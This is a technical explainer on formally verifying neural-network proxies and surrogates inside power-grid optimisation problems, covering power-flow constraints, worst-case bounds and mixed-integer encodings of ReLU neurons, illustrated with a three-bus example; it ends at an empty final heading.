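# Verifying neural networks inside power-system optimisation problems with network constraints

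## Grid operation problems and the neural networks used in them

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network meets a stated requirement for every input in a given set, not only those tested. In power systems, the requirement usually concerns a physical limit, such as the rating of a generator or the capacity of a line. Grid operators keep within these limits by solving optimisation problems around the clock, and researchers now train neural networks to replace all or the slowest parts of this optimisation. The networks can be thousands of times faster. Before an operator can rely on one, someone has to work out how badly it can go wrong, and for a grid, that calculation must include the laws of power flow as constraints. Developers designed the fastest verification software for simpler problems without these constraints.

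### Buses, lines and a three-bus ring

A grid consists of buses and lines. A bus is a junction, often a substation, where generators feed power in and loads (towns, factories) draw it out. A line carries power from one bus to another. The wires store almost no energy, so the power entering each bus must equal the power leaving it at every moment. This condition, called power balance, gives one equality constraint per bus. Each line also has a limit on how much power it can carry before it overheats, which gives two inequality constraints per line because power can flow in either direction.

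An operator chooses how much each generator produces but not which way the power goes. Power divides among the available paths according to their electrical properties, which can overload a line even in a very small grid. Take three buses at the corners of a triangle, joined by identical lines with a limit of 50 MW each. Bus 1 has a cheap generator ($20 per MWh), bus 2 an expensive one ($50 per MWh), and bus 3 a load of 90 MW. Suppose the cheap generator supplies the whole load. Its power can reach bus 3 directly or through bus 2. The path through bus 2 is two lines long and impedes the flow twice as much, so it carries half as much power. The direct line therefore carries 60 MW and the other two lines carry 30 MW each. Power balance holds at every bus, but the direct line is 10 MW over its limit while the other two are 20 MW below theirs.

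Producing some of the power elsewhere solves this. If the two generators produce g₁ and g₂ MW, two-thirds of g₁ and one-third of g₂ flow along the line from bus 1 to bus 3, so that line carries (2g₁ + g₂)/3 MW. Since g₁ + g₂ = 90, the flow stays within 50 MW only if g₁ is at most 60. The cheapest permitted dispatch is therefore 60 MW from bus 1 and 30 MW from bus 2. The lines into bus 3 then carry 50 and 40 MW, the line between the generators carries 10 MW, and the hourly cost rises from $1,800 to $2,700.

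### The problems that operators solve

**DC power flow** is the linear model that produces those thirds. Each bus has a phase angle θ, which measures the timing of its alternating voltage relative to a reference bus. The flow from bus i to bus j is b(θᵢ − θⱼ), where b is a constant of the line. With b = 1,000 MW per radian, angles of 0.05, 0.04 and 0 radians at the three buses reproduce the flows of 50, 40 and 10 MW. The model describes alternating current, but it is called DC because its equations resemble those of a direct-current circuit. It neglects losses and treats every voltage magnitude as constant, and all its equations are linear equalities.

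**AC power flow** drops these simplifications. On a line without losses, the active power (the part that does useful work) is b·vᵢ·vⱼ·sin(θᵢ − θⱼ), where v is the voltage magnitude at each end relative to its nominal value. The DC model sets both magnitudes to 1 and replaces the sine with the angle difference. AC power flow also has a second set of equations for reactive power, which flows back and forth between source and load and strongly affects voltage. The equality constraints are now nonlinear, and the inequality constraints include voltage limits.

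**Optimal power flow** (OPF) is the problem of finding the generator outputs that meet the load at least cost. Its equality constraints are power balance and the flow equations, and its inequality constraints are the line and generator limits. The basic form has no on/off choices. The ring above was a DC-OPF, which is a linear program, so solvers reliably find its true optimum. AC-OPF is non-convex, so a solver may stop at a local optimum. System operators in the United States run economic dispatch, a problem related to DC-OPF, every five minutes (Van Hentenryck, 2025, *Optimization Learning*).

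**Unit commitment** comes earlier, usually the day before, and determines which generators run. Each generator has a 0/1 variable z for each period, and its output p must satisfy z·Pmin ≤ p ≤ z·Pmax, so it produces nothing when off and between Pmin and Pmax when on. If the expensive generator in the ring cannot run below 40 MW, it must produce 40 MW even though 30 would be enough, because switching it off overloads a line. This brings the cost to $3,000. *Neural Two-Stage Stochastic Optimization for Solving Unit Commitment Problem* (Shao, Qin and Yu, 2025) uses a typical formulation, in which power balance is an equality, while line limits, limits on how fast a unit can change its output, and minimum on and off times are inequalities.

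**N-1 security** requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single component. The ring fails this requirement at 90 MW whatever the dispatch, because losing either line into bus 3 leaves one path of 50 MW. The requirement therefore reduces the load the ring can serve from 100 MW to at most 50 MW. Each possible outage adds its own copy of the equalities and inequalities to the problem. Alternatively, the outage can be an unknown. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis, 2023) gives each of m lines a 0/1 status and requires at least m − 1 to be in service, so the search for the worst outage becomes a choice of which line, if any, to switch off.

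### Predicting the solution, or replacing a constraint

Neural networks can be used in these problems in two ways. An *optimisation proxy* replaces the solver. It takes the problem's data, typically the loads, and predicts the whole solution, typically the generator outputs. A *neural surrogate* replaces one difficult constraint or calculation. A conventional solver still does the optimisation, with the network as one of the problem's constraints.

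Proxies are attractive because they are fast. On a 30,000-bus test grid, the proxy that Van Hentenryck describes handles a batch of 256 economic dispatch problems in about 12 milliseconds on a graphics processor, while the commercial solver Gurobi takes about 4.7 seconds to solve one on a processor core. Simulating one possible course of the next 24 hours requires solving 288 dispatch problems, which takes about 15 minutes with a solver and about 5 seconds with the proxy. An operator could therefore examine thousands of possible courses in time to act on them.

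The weakness is that nothing forces a prediction to satisfy an equality constraint exactly. In the same experiments, an ordinary network trained to imitate solved examples violated the power balance constraint on every test case in each of six grids. Van Hentenryck therefore reserves the word "proxy" for networks that end in a repair layer, a fixed calculation that moves the prediction to a feasible point. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) also uses the word for networks without a repair layer.

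A surrogate is attractive when most of the difficulty comes from one part of the problem. In *Enhanced Optimal Power Flow Using a Trained Neural Network Surrogate*, Panagi, Spanias and Aristidou (2026) replace only the calculation of voltages from power injections, for a 146-node low-voltage network in Cyprus. The rest of the OPF is unchanged, so an operator can add a constraint or change the objective without retraining the neural network, whereas a proxy would generally need retraining. They reported solving times below one second and voltage errors below 1 volt in the cases they examined. Shao and colleagues put a neural network inside unit commitment to estimate the expected running cost over many scenarios of demand and renewable output. Their method was more than 100 times faster than conventional solvers in most cases, with costs within 1% of the optimum. Surrogates can also replace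 constraints other than power flow. In *Input Convex Neural Network as a Surrogate in Stability-Constrained Optimization* (2026), a neural network scores the grid's stability from the generators' on/off status and the renewable output, and unit commitment must keep the score at or above zero in each of 24 periods.

The clearest test of a power-flow surrogate in unit commitment comes from Kody, Chevalier and colleagues, in *Modeling the AC Power Flow Equations with Optimally Compact Neural Networks*. Unit commitment with the full AC equations combines on/off choices with nonlinear equalities, and utilities normally fall back on the DC model. Kody and colleagues started from a linear approximation of the AC equations around one operating point and trained a small network to correct it:

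y = J*x + r* + w₂·max(0, w₁ᵀx + b)

Here x holds the voltage magnitudes and angles, y holds the power injections and line flows, and J*x + r* is the linear approximation. The last term adds a nonlinear correction using only 20 to 30 neurons. A solver can represent each neuron exactly with one 0/1 variable (the mixed-integer encoding), so 30 neurons over 24 hours add 720 such variables.

They then solved unit commitment for 30 load patterns on each of three grids, once each with the surrogate, the plain linear approximation and the DC model. They judged each schedule by fixing its on/off decisions and checking whether an AC-OPF solver could find generator outputs that satisfied the full equations throughout the day.

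| Power flow model used for scheduling | 14 buses | 57 buses | 89 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural surrogate | 28 of 30 workable | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Linear approximation | 13 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| DC power flow | 0 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The surrogate failed only where both alternatives also failed, and nobody checked whether a workable schedule existed in those cases. The tie on 57 buses is probably weak evidence, since most schedules there kept every generator on all day. The grids are small, though, and the extra 0/1 variables made the problem slower to solve. Results also depended strongly on which power flow samples went into training. Kody and colleagues evaluated the network using sampled data and these schedules, and left a rigorous check of its accuracy to future work.

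That check matters more for a surrogate than its average error suggests, because a solver minimising cost searches the whole permitted region. If the surrogate underestimates a line flow somewhere in that region, the cheapest point that appears feasible may well be there. The risk with a proxy is more direct, since the dispatch it produces for some load pattern may overload a line.

### The standard verification question

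Most neural networks in this field are ReLU networks. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix, adds constants, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), to every result; the final layer omits the ReLU. The resulting function is piecewise linear, which suits DC-OPF because the optimal dispatch is also piecewise linear in the load.

In the ring, a single ReLU neuron can represent the exact solution for loads up to 100 MW. For a load d, the expensive generator supplies g₂ and the cheaper one supplies g₁ = d − g₂. The critical line carries (2d − g₂)/3, so its 50 MW limit requires g₂ ≥ 2d − 150. The expensive generator should run as little as possible, so the solution is g₂ = max(0, 2d − 150).

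To verify a network, one first writes the requirement as a safety margin f(x), a number that is at least zero when the requirement holds for input x. Then one specifies the permitted inputs, commonly a box, meaning a lower and an upper limit for each input. The standard question is the value of

γ = min f(x) over all x in the box.

The property holds for every permitted input if and only if γ ≥ 0. For the critical line in the ring, with loads from 60 to 90 MW, the margin is f(d) = 50 − (2d − g₂)/3, where g₂ is now the network's prediction.

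Suppose training produces g₂ = max(0, 2.5d − 190), which is close to the right answer. Tests at loads of 60, 70, 80 and 90 MW give margins of 10, 3.3, 0 and 1.7 MW, all acceptable. At 76 MW, however, the neuron's output is still zero and the line carries 50.7 MW. Every load strictly between 75 and 80 MW causes an overload, and none of the tested loads is in that range.

With one input, a finer set of tests would find the fault, but real grids have too many inputs for that. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) trained DC-OPF proxies on a 118-bus grid with 99 loads, each free to vary between 60% and 100% of its maximum. On the test set, the largest line overload averaged 1.35 MW per case. The worst overload among all 100,000 training and test samples was 15.6 MW. The true worst case, found by solving the verification problem exactly, was 510.8 MW, nearly 33 times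 larger (all three figures are averages over five trained networks). The worst inputs lay on the boundary of the permitted load region, a 99-dimensional box with about 6 × 10²⁹ corners, so it is not surprising that 100,000 samples missed them. On a 57-bus grid, exact verification proved that no permitted load pattern could overload any line.

The margin at any tested input is an upper bound on γ, so a single negative margin refutes the property. Proving the property requires a *lower bound*, a number that γ cannot fall below. The usual way to get one is to solve a *relaxation*, an easier problem that allows everything the original allows and more. Minimising over a larger set can only give a smaller or equal answer, so if the relaxed minimum is at least zero, γ is too.

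How much this helps depends on the relaxation. The correct network for the ring, g₂ = max(0, 2d − 150), has a true minimum margin of 0. A relaxation that keeps only g₂ ≥ 0 gives a lower bound on the margin of 50 − 2d/3, which falls to −10 at a load of 90 MW. This bound is valid but doesn't show whether the line is safe. A relaxation that keeps only g₂ ≥ 2d − 150 gives a lower bound of 50 − 150/3 = 0 for every load, which proves that the line is safe.

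An *incomplete* verifier computes such bounds, or searches for counterexamples, and may end without an answer. A *complete* verifier always reaches an answer if it has enough time. It can do so by splitting the problem at 75 MW. The ring's neuron is off below that value and on above it, and within each case the network is a linear function that needs no relaxation. But the number of cases can double with every neuron that might be either on or off. Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) note in *E-Globe* that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

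A complete verifier often has to stop early, and then it too returns only a bound. Giraud and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN, one of the strongest complete verifiers, on an AC-OPF proxy for a 793-bus grid with a time limit of 300 seconds. Among 5,000 test samples, the largest violation of a generator's active power limit was 0.75 per unit (multiples of a base power fixed for the grid). The certified upper bound was 3,820 per unit. The true worst case lies between the two, a range far too wide to be useful to an operator. For a second network, which they had trained to keep such bounds small, the corresponding figures were 0.76 and 4.66.

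## Writing the property to be verified, with its network constraints

Giraud and colleagues' bounds for the 793-bus grid apply to one quantity, the violation of a generator's active power limit, over one set of loads, each between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. Another quantity or set of loads would have given different bounds. Turning "this neural network is safe" into an optimisation problem means choosing the quantity and the set of loads, deciding whether to check the limits separately or together, and then putting the grid's equations in the right place, since a misplaced equation can let an unsafe neural network pass.

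### Loads, quantities and limits

The set of loads to verify is usually a box, in which each load varies independently. Chevalier and colleagues let loads vary by 25% either side of nominal on a 300-bus grid. Venzke and colleagues allow any region defined by linear inequalities, so a user could also cap the total load, although they too tested boxes. A box may include load patterns that never occur. Giraud and colleagues drew their training loads with a correlation of 0.75, to reflect how real loads move together, but certified the whole box, including cases where one town is at its maximum load and its neighbour at its minimum. Verifying a property over the whole box therefore gives a stronger guarantee than an operator needs, and a violation may come from a load pattern that no operator will see.

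The width of the load range also affects the worst-case results. When Venzke and colleagues narrowed the range from 60–100% to 68–92% of maximum load without retraining, every worst-case figure on three grids fell below 20% of its original value. They suggest training on a wider range than the one in which the network will operate. A certificate may cover only a small part of the training range, so the two ranges are worth comparing. In the N-1 test that Chevalier and colleagues ran on a 4-bus grid, training loads ranged from 0 to 2 per unit, but verified loads ranged only from 0 to 0.1, which they chose for demonstration.

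The quantity being verified is usually a violation in physical units, such as how many megawatts a generator is above its maximum or below its minimum. Venzke and colleagues also bounded how much more a proxy's dispatch could cost than the true optimum. On the 118-bus grid, the extra cost was at most 1.6% of the cost of serving full load, but the same networks could violate a generator limit by 998 MW. A dispatch can be cheap because it ignores limits, so a bound on cost means little without a bound on violations.

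Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN check whether the violation is at most v for every permitted load. To find the size of the worst violation, Giraud and colleagues repeat this check in a binary search over v. They start with an interval from 0 to some large value and test its midpoint. If the verifier proves that no violation exceeds the midpoint, the midpoint becomes the new upper end. If it finds a counterexample, the violation there becomes the new lower end. If it times out, they raise the lower end to the midpoint without proof, so only the upper end is a guaranteed bound.

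A large grid has hundreds of limits. Checking them one at a time shows which components are at risk, and each check may need only part of the neural network. For example, the flow on a line depends on the voltages at its two ends, so a verifier can ignore the other voltages that the neural network predicts. Checking all limits together gives a single verdict from a single search. Both approaches lead to the same γ, but the joint check has to encode the smallest of the margins inside the problem, which takes extra 0/1 variables or extra neurons.

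### Two model problems

Chevalier and colleagues wrote out two verification problems that between them contain most of the difficulties. Problem 1 tests whether a DC-OPF proxy can ever dispatch a generator above its upper limit. It minimises a number t over all loads d in the box, subject to these constraints:

| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| g = NN(d) | The dispatch g is the network's prediction for the loads d. |
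| gᵢmax − gᵢ ≤ t + M·uᵢ, for each of n generators | If uᵢ = 0, t must be at least generator i's margin. If uᵢ = 1, the large constant M makes the constraint irrelevant. |
| u₁ + … + uₙ = n − 1 | Exactly one generator has uᵢ = 0. |
| uᵢ is 0 or 1 | A generator either sets t or does not. |

If three generators have margins of 12, −3 and 7 MW, the smallest possible t is −3, reached by setting u to 0 for the second generator and 1 for the others. The minimum of t over all loads is γ. On the 300-bus grid, the proxy failed at the nominal generator limits and at limits 10% higher, but passed at limits 20% higher.

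Problem 1 contains no grid equations, which is a serious gap because a neural network that predicted zero output from every generator would pass even though the generators served no load. The problem also omits the generators' lower limits, which would need constraints of the same form.

Problem 2 tests whether a proxy trained to give N-1 secure dispatches can ever overload a line, with all m lines in service or with any one of them out. It again minimises t over the loads in the box:

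| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| g = NN(d) | The dispatch is the network's prediction. |
| −M(1 − sₖ) ≤ fₖ − bₖ(θᵢ − θⱼ) ≤ M(1 − sₖ) | If line k, from bus i to bus j, is in service (sₖ = 1), its flow fₖ obeys the DC power flow equation. If it is out (sₖ = 0), the equation no longer applies. |
| −M·sₖ ≤ fₖ ≤ M·sₖ | A line that is out carries no power. |
| gᵢ − dᵢ = flows leaving bus i − flows arriving at bus i | Power balance holds at every bus. |
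| fₖmax − fₖ ≤ t + M·uₖ | If uₖ = 0, t must be at least the margin to line k's upper limit. |
| fₖ − fₖmin ≤ t + M·vₖ | If vₖ = 0, t must be at least the margin to its lower limit, which applies to flow in the opposite direction. |
| sum of all uₖ and vₖ = 2m − 1 | Exactly one of the 2m limits sets t. |
| sum of all sₖ ≥ m − 1 | At most one line is out. |
| sₖ, uₖ and vₖ are 0 or 1 | A line is in or out, and a limit sets t or does not. |

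In the three-bus ring, suppose the load is 60 MW and the neural network assigns all of it to the generator at bus 1. With every line in service, the direct line carries 40 MW and the other two carry 20 MW each, all below the 50 MW limit. With the direct line out, all 60 MW flows through bus 2, and both remaining lines have a margin of −10 MW. The search finds this outage because it gives the smallest t.

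The flows, phase angles and line statuses are auxiliary variables that are neither inputs nor outputs of the neural network. Chevalier and colleagues handle Problem 1 by adding layers to the neural network, and they handle the linear constraints of Problem 2 with Lagrange multipliers.

### Where a grid equation can enter

A grid equation can restrict the inputs, impose a requirement on the outputs, or define auxiliary variables. Power balance in the ring, g₁ + g₂ = d, can do any of these, depending on what the neural network receives and predicts.

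Suppose a neural network receives g₁, g₂ and d and classifies the operating point as secure or insecure. The grid cannot operate at a point where generation and load differ, so the verifier should search only inputs that satisfy power balance.

If the network receives only d and predicts both generator outputs, power balance is a requirement, and the verifier should look for loads at which the predicted outputs do not sum to d. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark of this kind for AC-OPF. Each of its networks has one part that predicts the solution and another that calculates how far the prediction violates each constraint. Competitors must prove or refute four properties, including power balance at the buses and the thermal limits of lines.

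If the network predicts only g₂, power balance determines the other output, g₁ = d − g₂. On every grid, the proxies of Venzke and colleagues likewise predict the output of all generators except one, the *slack generator*, which produces whatever is needed to match the load. Venzke and colleagues also eliminate the phase angles. For a fixed set of lines, the dispatch and loads determine the angles, so they solve for the angles in advance and write each line flow as a linear function of dispatch and load, such as (2g₁ + g₂)/3 in the ring.

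The choice affects the verdict. A restriction removes cases from the search, so it can never lower γ, while a requirement adds a way to fail, so it can never raise γ. Entering a requirement as a restriction is therefore dangerous, because it excludes from the search every case in which the network violates the equation. A definition is harmless if it gives exactly one value for every input. If it allows several, as with the line statuses in Problem 2, the search takes the worst of them. If it allows none for some input, it acts as a restriction and removes that input from the search.

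### Predicted equalities and tolerances

Unlike an inequality, an equality leaves no margin for error. A ReLU network's predictions of g₁ and g₂ add up to d at every load in a range only if its weights cancel exactly, and ordinary training does not achieve this. We can instead hope to certify the pair of inequalities −ε ≤ g₁ + g₂ − d ≤ ε, where ε is a tolerance.

Someone then has to choose ε. The organisers of the competition benchmark adjusted the violation threshold and the input range until a simple gradient-based attack no longer found a violation. This produces interesting test cases, but the threshold isn't based on how much mismatch a grid can tolerate. Giraud and colleagues, following earlier work, accept a mismatch of up to 1% between total generation and total load. A small total mismatch can hide large ones at individual buses, because surpluses at some buses cancel shortfalls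 at others. On the 793-bus grid, their standard voltage-predicting network had an average active power mismatch of 0.8% in total but 10.5% when measured load by load. A generator can absorb the mismatch at its own bus, but nothing can absorb it at a bus with only a load. Giraud and colleagues' certified bounds cover generator limits, line flows and voltages but not this mismatch, so they apply to a grid serving somewhat different loads from the ones requested.

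A tolerance on power balance also reduces the margin on line limits. If the predictions in the ring may fall short by 2 MW and the generator at bus 1 makes up the difference, the flow on the direct line rises by two-thirds of the shortfall. A line-limit check based on the predicted dispatch therefore needs a margin of at least 1.3 MW.

The alternative is to satisfy the equality by construction, using a slack generator. Power balance is then exact, and the slack generator absorbs all the prediction error. Venzke and colleagues trained 35 networks across seven grids. The worst generator violation was at the slack generator in 18 of them, and the worst line violation was on a line connected directly to the slack bus in 24. The properties checked therefore have to include the slack generator's limits.

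Giraud and colleagues also tested neural networks for AC-OPF that predict generator outputs and voltages and leave the balancing to a conventional power flow solver. Power then balances exactly whenever the solver converges. But the solver is iterative, so there is no fixed formula through which to propagate bounds. They could therefore certify only the generator quantities that the neural network predicts directly, not the line flows or the other voltages.

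### What happens when power balance is left out

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) measured this most clearly, in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*. They trained networks to classify operating points of a 9-bus grid as safe or unsafe, where "safe" means that a DC power flow stays within all limits after any one of six line outages. The networks took four inputs, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1: the outputs of two generators, a load between 0 and 200 MW, and the output of a wind farm between 0 and 300 MW. A third generator was the slack, so it was not an input. They verified one ordinary network, which was 98.3% accurate on test data, and one with 80% of its weights set to zero, which was 97.8% accurate.

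The box of inputs includes many points that the grid cannot reach. With high wind and no load, for example, the slack generator would have to absorb all the wind power. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis excluded such points with one restriction: total load minus the output of the other generators and the wind farm must lie within the slack generator's limits. They then measured three things with and without it:

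| Quantity, as % of input range | Network | Without power balance | With power balance | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region around maximum generation and load that the network always classifies as unsafe | ordinary | 50.7 | 54.4 | 53.7 |
| | sparse | 48.7 | 54.4 | 53.7 |
| Region around minimum generation and load that it always classifies as safe | ordinary | 29.2 | 29.3 | 31.7 |
| | sparse | 32.7 | 32.7 | 31.7 |
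| Highest wind output that it ever classifies as safe | ordinary | 97.4 | 90.3 | 92.5 |
| | sparse | 99.1 | 89.0 | 92.5 |

Without power balance, the ordinary network appears to accept up to 292 MW of wind, which would be dangerous because the grid can take only 277.5 MW. With power balance, it accepts at most 271 MW, so it is slightly too cautious on this measure. The result for the unsafe region reverses in the same way. Omitting power balance had produced false alarms from operating points that cannot occur. Leaving out a valid restriction therefore errs on the safe side, because the verifier searches more cases than it needs to. Any pass still holds, but a failure may come from a case that cannot occur.

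The safe region around minimum load hardly changed. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis estimated its true size at 31.7% by heavy sampling. Sampling can miss unsafe points but cannot falsely identify them, so the true region is no larger than that. The sparse network's guaranteed region extends to 32.7%, so it must contain unsafe points that the network classifies as safe. The guarantee is still correct, because it covers only the network's output and not the actual safety of the grid.

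### Loads the grid cannot serve

The ring can deliver at most 100 MW to bus 3. If the load range runs from 60 to 110 MW, every proxy fails, because no dispatch can serve a load above 100 MW within the limits. The negative γ then results from the grid's capacity and gives no information about the neural network. Venzke and colleagues stopped at 100% of maximum load because they found that higher loads often left the DC-OPF without a solution.

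The mistake is easy to make because it doesn't show up in the training data. Chevalier and colleagues discarded sampled loads that had no N-1 secure dispatch, which is sensible when the aim is to learn solutions. A verifier given a box searches all of it, including any such loads. The box can contain loads that the grid cannot serve even when the total load is modest, for instance when high loads cluster behind one weak line.

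For DC models, the filter is a second dispatch g′, added as auxiliary variables that are independent of the neural network. This dispatch must satisfy power balance and every generator and line limit, which excludes any load for which no such g′ exists. For N-1 security, g′ must meet the limits under every outage, so it needs a separate copy of the flow equations for each one. A single copy with line status as a free variable would not enforce this, because the solver could select the outage under which g′ most easily meets the limits. If the excluded loads can occur in practice, the operator still needs a plan for them, such as disconnecting some customers.

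### Constraints with no solution

The opposite error lets a bad neural network pass verification. Adding up the power balance equations of Problem 2 over all buses cancels the flows, since every line leaves one bus and arrives at another. The sum therefore requires total generation to equal total load. Problem 2 has no term for a mismatch, so it covers only those loads at which the neural network's predicted generation exactly equals the total load.

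The faulty proxy for the ring, g₂ = max(0, 2.5d − 190), overloads the direct line at every load between 75 and 80 MW. Suppose the network also predicts g₁, and the two predictions add up to 0.9d + 8. Between 60 and 90 MW, this total is within 2 MW of the load, but it equals the load only at 80 MW, where the direct line carries exactly 50 MW. With all lines in service, the constraints therefore limit the verifier's search to that single load. The verifier finds a margin of zero and passes the network, missing the overloads because they occur at loads the constraints exclude.

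If the total had been wrong at every load, the constraints would have had no solution. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so any property would pass, including false ones. This could realistically happen with ordinary proxies, since the ones Van Hentenryck tested broke power balance on every test case. A slack generator prevents this by making the balance solvable at every load.

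Two other constraints can have the same effect. The first is a bound on phase angles, which some solution methods need. In the ring, with bus 3 as the reference, limiting the angle at bus 1 to 0.05 radians caps the direct line's flow at 50 MW, so no overload can appear. Chevalier and colleagues therefore want such bounds as tight as possible without removing any feasible point. The second is power balance when an outage splits the grid in two. Each part would then have to balance separately, which a fixed dispatch will rarely achieve, so the search skips that outage, which is often one of the most serious.

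Simple checks catch most of these mistakes. One is to keep the constraints, drop the property, and find the smallest and largest value that each load can take. In the example above, both values would be 80 MW instead of 60 MW and 90 MW. Another is to submit a property known to be false. If it passes verification, the constraints are wrong.

### Stating the property for a surrogate

Verifying a surrogate means covering every point that the solver could choose, so a box of loads is not enough. If a surrogate ŝ(x) stands in for a true safety index s(x), and the solver enforces ŝ(x) ≥ λ, the full verification problem is

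γ = min s(x) over all x that satisfy the other grid constraints and ŝ(x) ≥ λ.

The problem is constrained by power balance and the line limits, and the neural network appears in another constraint. A positive γ means that every point the solver could accept is truly safe. But the problem contains the true index s, which must therefore be in a form that a verifier can handle.

Transient stability has no such form. A grid is transiently stable if its generators keep turning in step after a fault, and checking this requires simulating differential equations, which can take tens of seconds per case. Su and Zhao (2024), in *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control with Renewable Energy*, trained a neural network to estimate a stability index in under 0.01 seconds. The index is 100(360 − δ)/(360 + δ), where δ is the largest angle in degrees between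 any two generator rotors during the simulation, and a positive value means the grid is stable. They put the estimate inside an OPF for a 500-bus model of the South Carolina grid and required it to be at least a threshold λ.

They then verified each dispatch the OPF produced. They defined a box around the dispatch and the load forecast, with 20% variation for renewable sources, 8% for conventional generators and 10% for loads, and used α,β-CROWN to test whether the verdict "stable" held throughout the box. If it did not, they raised λ and solved the OPF again. Without this loop, the dispatch cost $19,035.6 and had an estimated index of 61.3, but two of several hundred random points in the box were unstable in simulation. After seven rounds, λ had settled at 63.3. The final dispatch shifted 25.5 MW from one generator to another, cost $22.2 more, and showed no instability in a large number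 of further simulations.

The extra security appears to cost little, but the certificate covers less than the full problem above. The verified network is a stable/unstable classifier with 99.15% accuracy. The OPF uses a different network, trained to estimate the index, and its average error of 1.86 is almost as large as the 2.0 points by which the loop raised the index. Both networks only approximate the grid, and as on the 9-bus grid, proving that a classifier's answer stays the same does not show that it is correct.

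The box also does not require power to balance, so generators can fall by 8% while loads rise by 10%. This is conservative and may have made the final dispatch slightly more expensive than necessary. In the third round, with λ at 67.5, the OPF did not converge, but the verifier still returned "safe" for the dispatch where the solver stopped. Su and Zhao explain that this dispatch met the stability constraint but violated others in the OPF. Their procedure then lowered λ, but a user who looked only at the verifier's output would have accepted a dispatch that the grid could not use.

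## Solving the constrained problem exactly as a mixed-integer program

Su and Zhao's verifier left out other grid limits, so it returned "safe" for a dispatch that broke them. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) can include them all. It minimises or maximises a linear objective subject to linear equalities and inequalities, with some variables restricted to integers such as 0 or 1. Power balance, DC power flow and line limits are already linear, so only the neurons need rewriting.

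### One neuron as four inequalities

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, set out the encoding that later work on power grids adopted. Let z be a neuron's input, after the weights and the constant, and let y = max(0, z) be its output. Suppose z provably stays between a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound u. A 0/1 variable a then records whether the neuron is on:

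y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

When a = 0, the condition y ≤ u·a makes y zero, and y ≥ z then requires z to be zero or less. When a = 1, the last condition becomes y ≤ z, so y equals z.

The faulty proxy for the three-bus ring is g₂ = max(0, 2.5d − 190). For loads between 60 and 90 MW, the neuron's input ranges from −40 to 35, so l = −40 and u = 35. At a load of 84 MW, the input is 20. Setting a = 0 would require an output that is at most 0 and at least 20, which is impossible, so a must be 1. The output is then 20 MW, the correct value.

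The grid's equations go in alongside these four inequalities. With bus 3 as the reference, the whole problem is to minimise 50 − 1,000θ₁, the margin on the direct line, subject to:

| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 60 ≤ d ≤ 90 | The load stays in its permitted range. |
| the four inequalities for g₂, with a = 0 or 1 | g₂ is the network's prediction. |
| g₁ = 1,000(θ₁ − θ₂) + 1,000θ₁ | Power balances at bus 1. |
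| g₂ = 1,000(θ₂ − θ₁) + 1,000θ₂ | Power balances at bus 2. |
| d = 1,000θ₁ + 1,000θ₂ | Power balances at bus 3. |

Solvers such as Gurobi use branch and bound. They first relax the problem by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program. If its lower bound on γ is inconclusive, they split the problem into the cases a = 0 and a = 1 and bound each one. Here a = 0 allows loads up to 76 MW and a = 1 allows loads from 76 MW upwards. The lowest margin is −0.67 MW in both cases, at exactly 76 MW, so the solver returns both the size of the worst overload and the load that causes it. A cap on total load or a limit on the slack generator would each add one linear constraint.

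### Why the bounds on each neuron matter

The encoding is exact for any valid l and u, but loose values make the relaxation much weaker. For example, the line from bus 2 to bus 3 carries (d + g₂)/3 MW, and its smallest margin under the faulty proxy is 8.3 MW, at a load of 90 MW. With l = −40 and u = 35, the relaxation gives exactly this margin and proves the line safe without any splitting. With l = −100 and u = 100, a can equal 0.675, where the upper limits allow g₂ to reach 67.5 MW although the neuron's real output is 35. The bound on the margin then falls to −2.5 MW, which is too low to prove the line safe. With l = −1,000 and u = 1,000, the bound is −152.5 MW.

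Splitting this one neuron into its two cases corrects the problem caused by wide bounds and requires solving only two small linear programs, but a larger network can have too many cases to solve this way. Bounds that are too narrow are worse because they make the answer wrong. Setting u = 20 in the ring, for example, would remove every load above 84 MW from the search without warning.

Good bounds can also remove 0/1 variables. A neuron is always on if l is at least zero and always off if u is at most zero, so neither case needs a 0/1 variable. The fastest way to get bounds is interval arithmetic, which passes ranges through the network layer by layer as if the neurons in a layer were independent. Suppose two neurons compute max(0, d − 60) and max(0, d − 70), and a neuron in the next layer takes the difference between them. For loads from 60 to 90 MW, their outputs range from 0 to 30 and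 from 0 to 20, so interval arithmetic puts the difference between −20 and 30. But both neurons depend on the same load, so the difference lies between 0 and 10. Two linear programs, which minimise and maximise the difference over the relaxed neurons, give this true range and show that the next neuron is always on.

Tjeng and colleagues compute bounds with intervals first and use linear programs only for neurons that could still be either on or off. This cut the average total time from 7.8 to 3.5 seconds per case on a classifier of handwritten digits. The set of inputs mattered far more, since computing bounds for all possible images instead of just the small region in question raised the average solving time from 0.08 to 56 seconds. For a grid, this means recomputing the bounds whenever the load range narrows. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*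 (2024) extends bound tightening to larger networks by optimising over a few layers at a time, in parallel. It produced much tighter bounds than fast propagation methods and settled some previously open competition problems.

Even the tightest bounds l and u leave some slack in the relaxation when a neuron has several inputs. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) gives the example of a neuron max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) with both inputs between 0 and 1. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 its output is 0, but the relaxation allows 0.25. Extra inequalities called cutting planes can remove this slack, but they make every linear program larger.

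### From a yes or no to a number of megawatts

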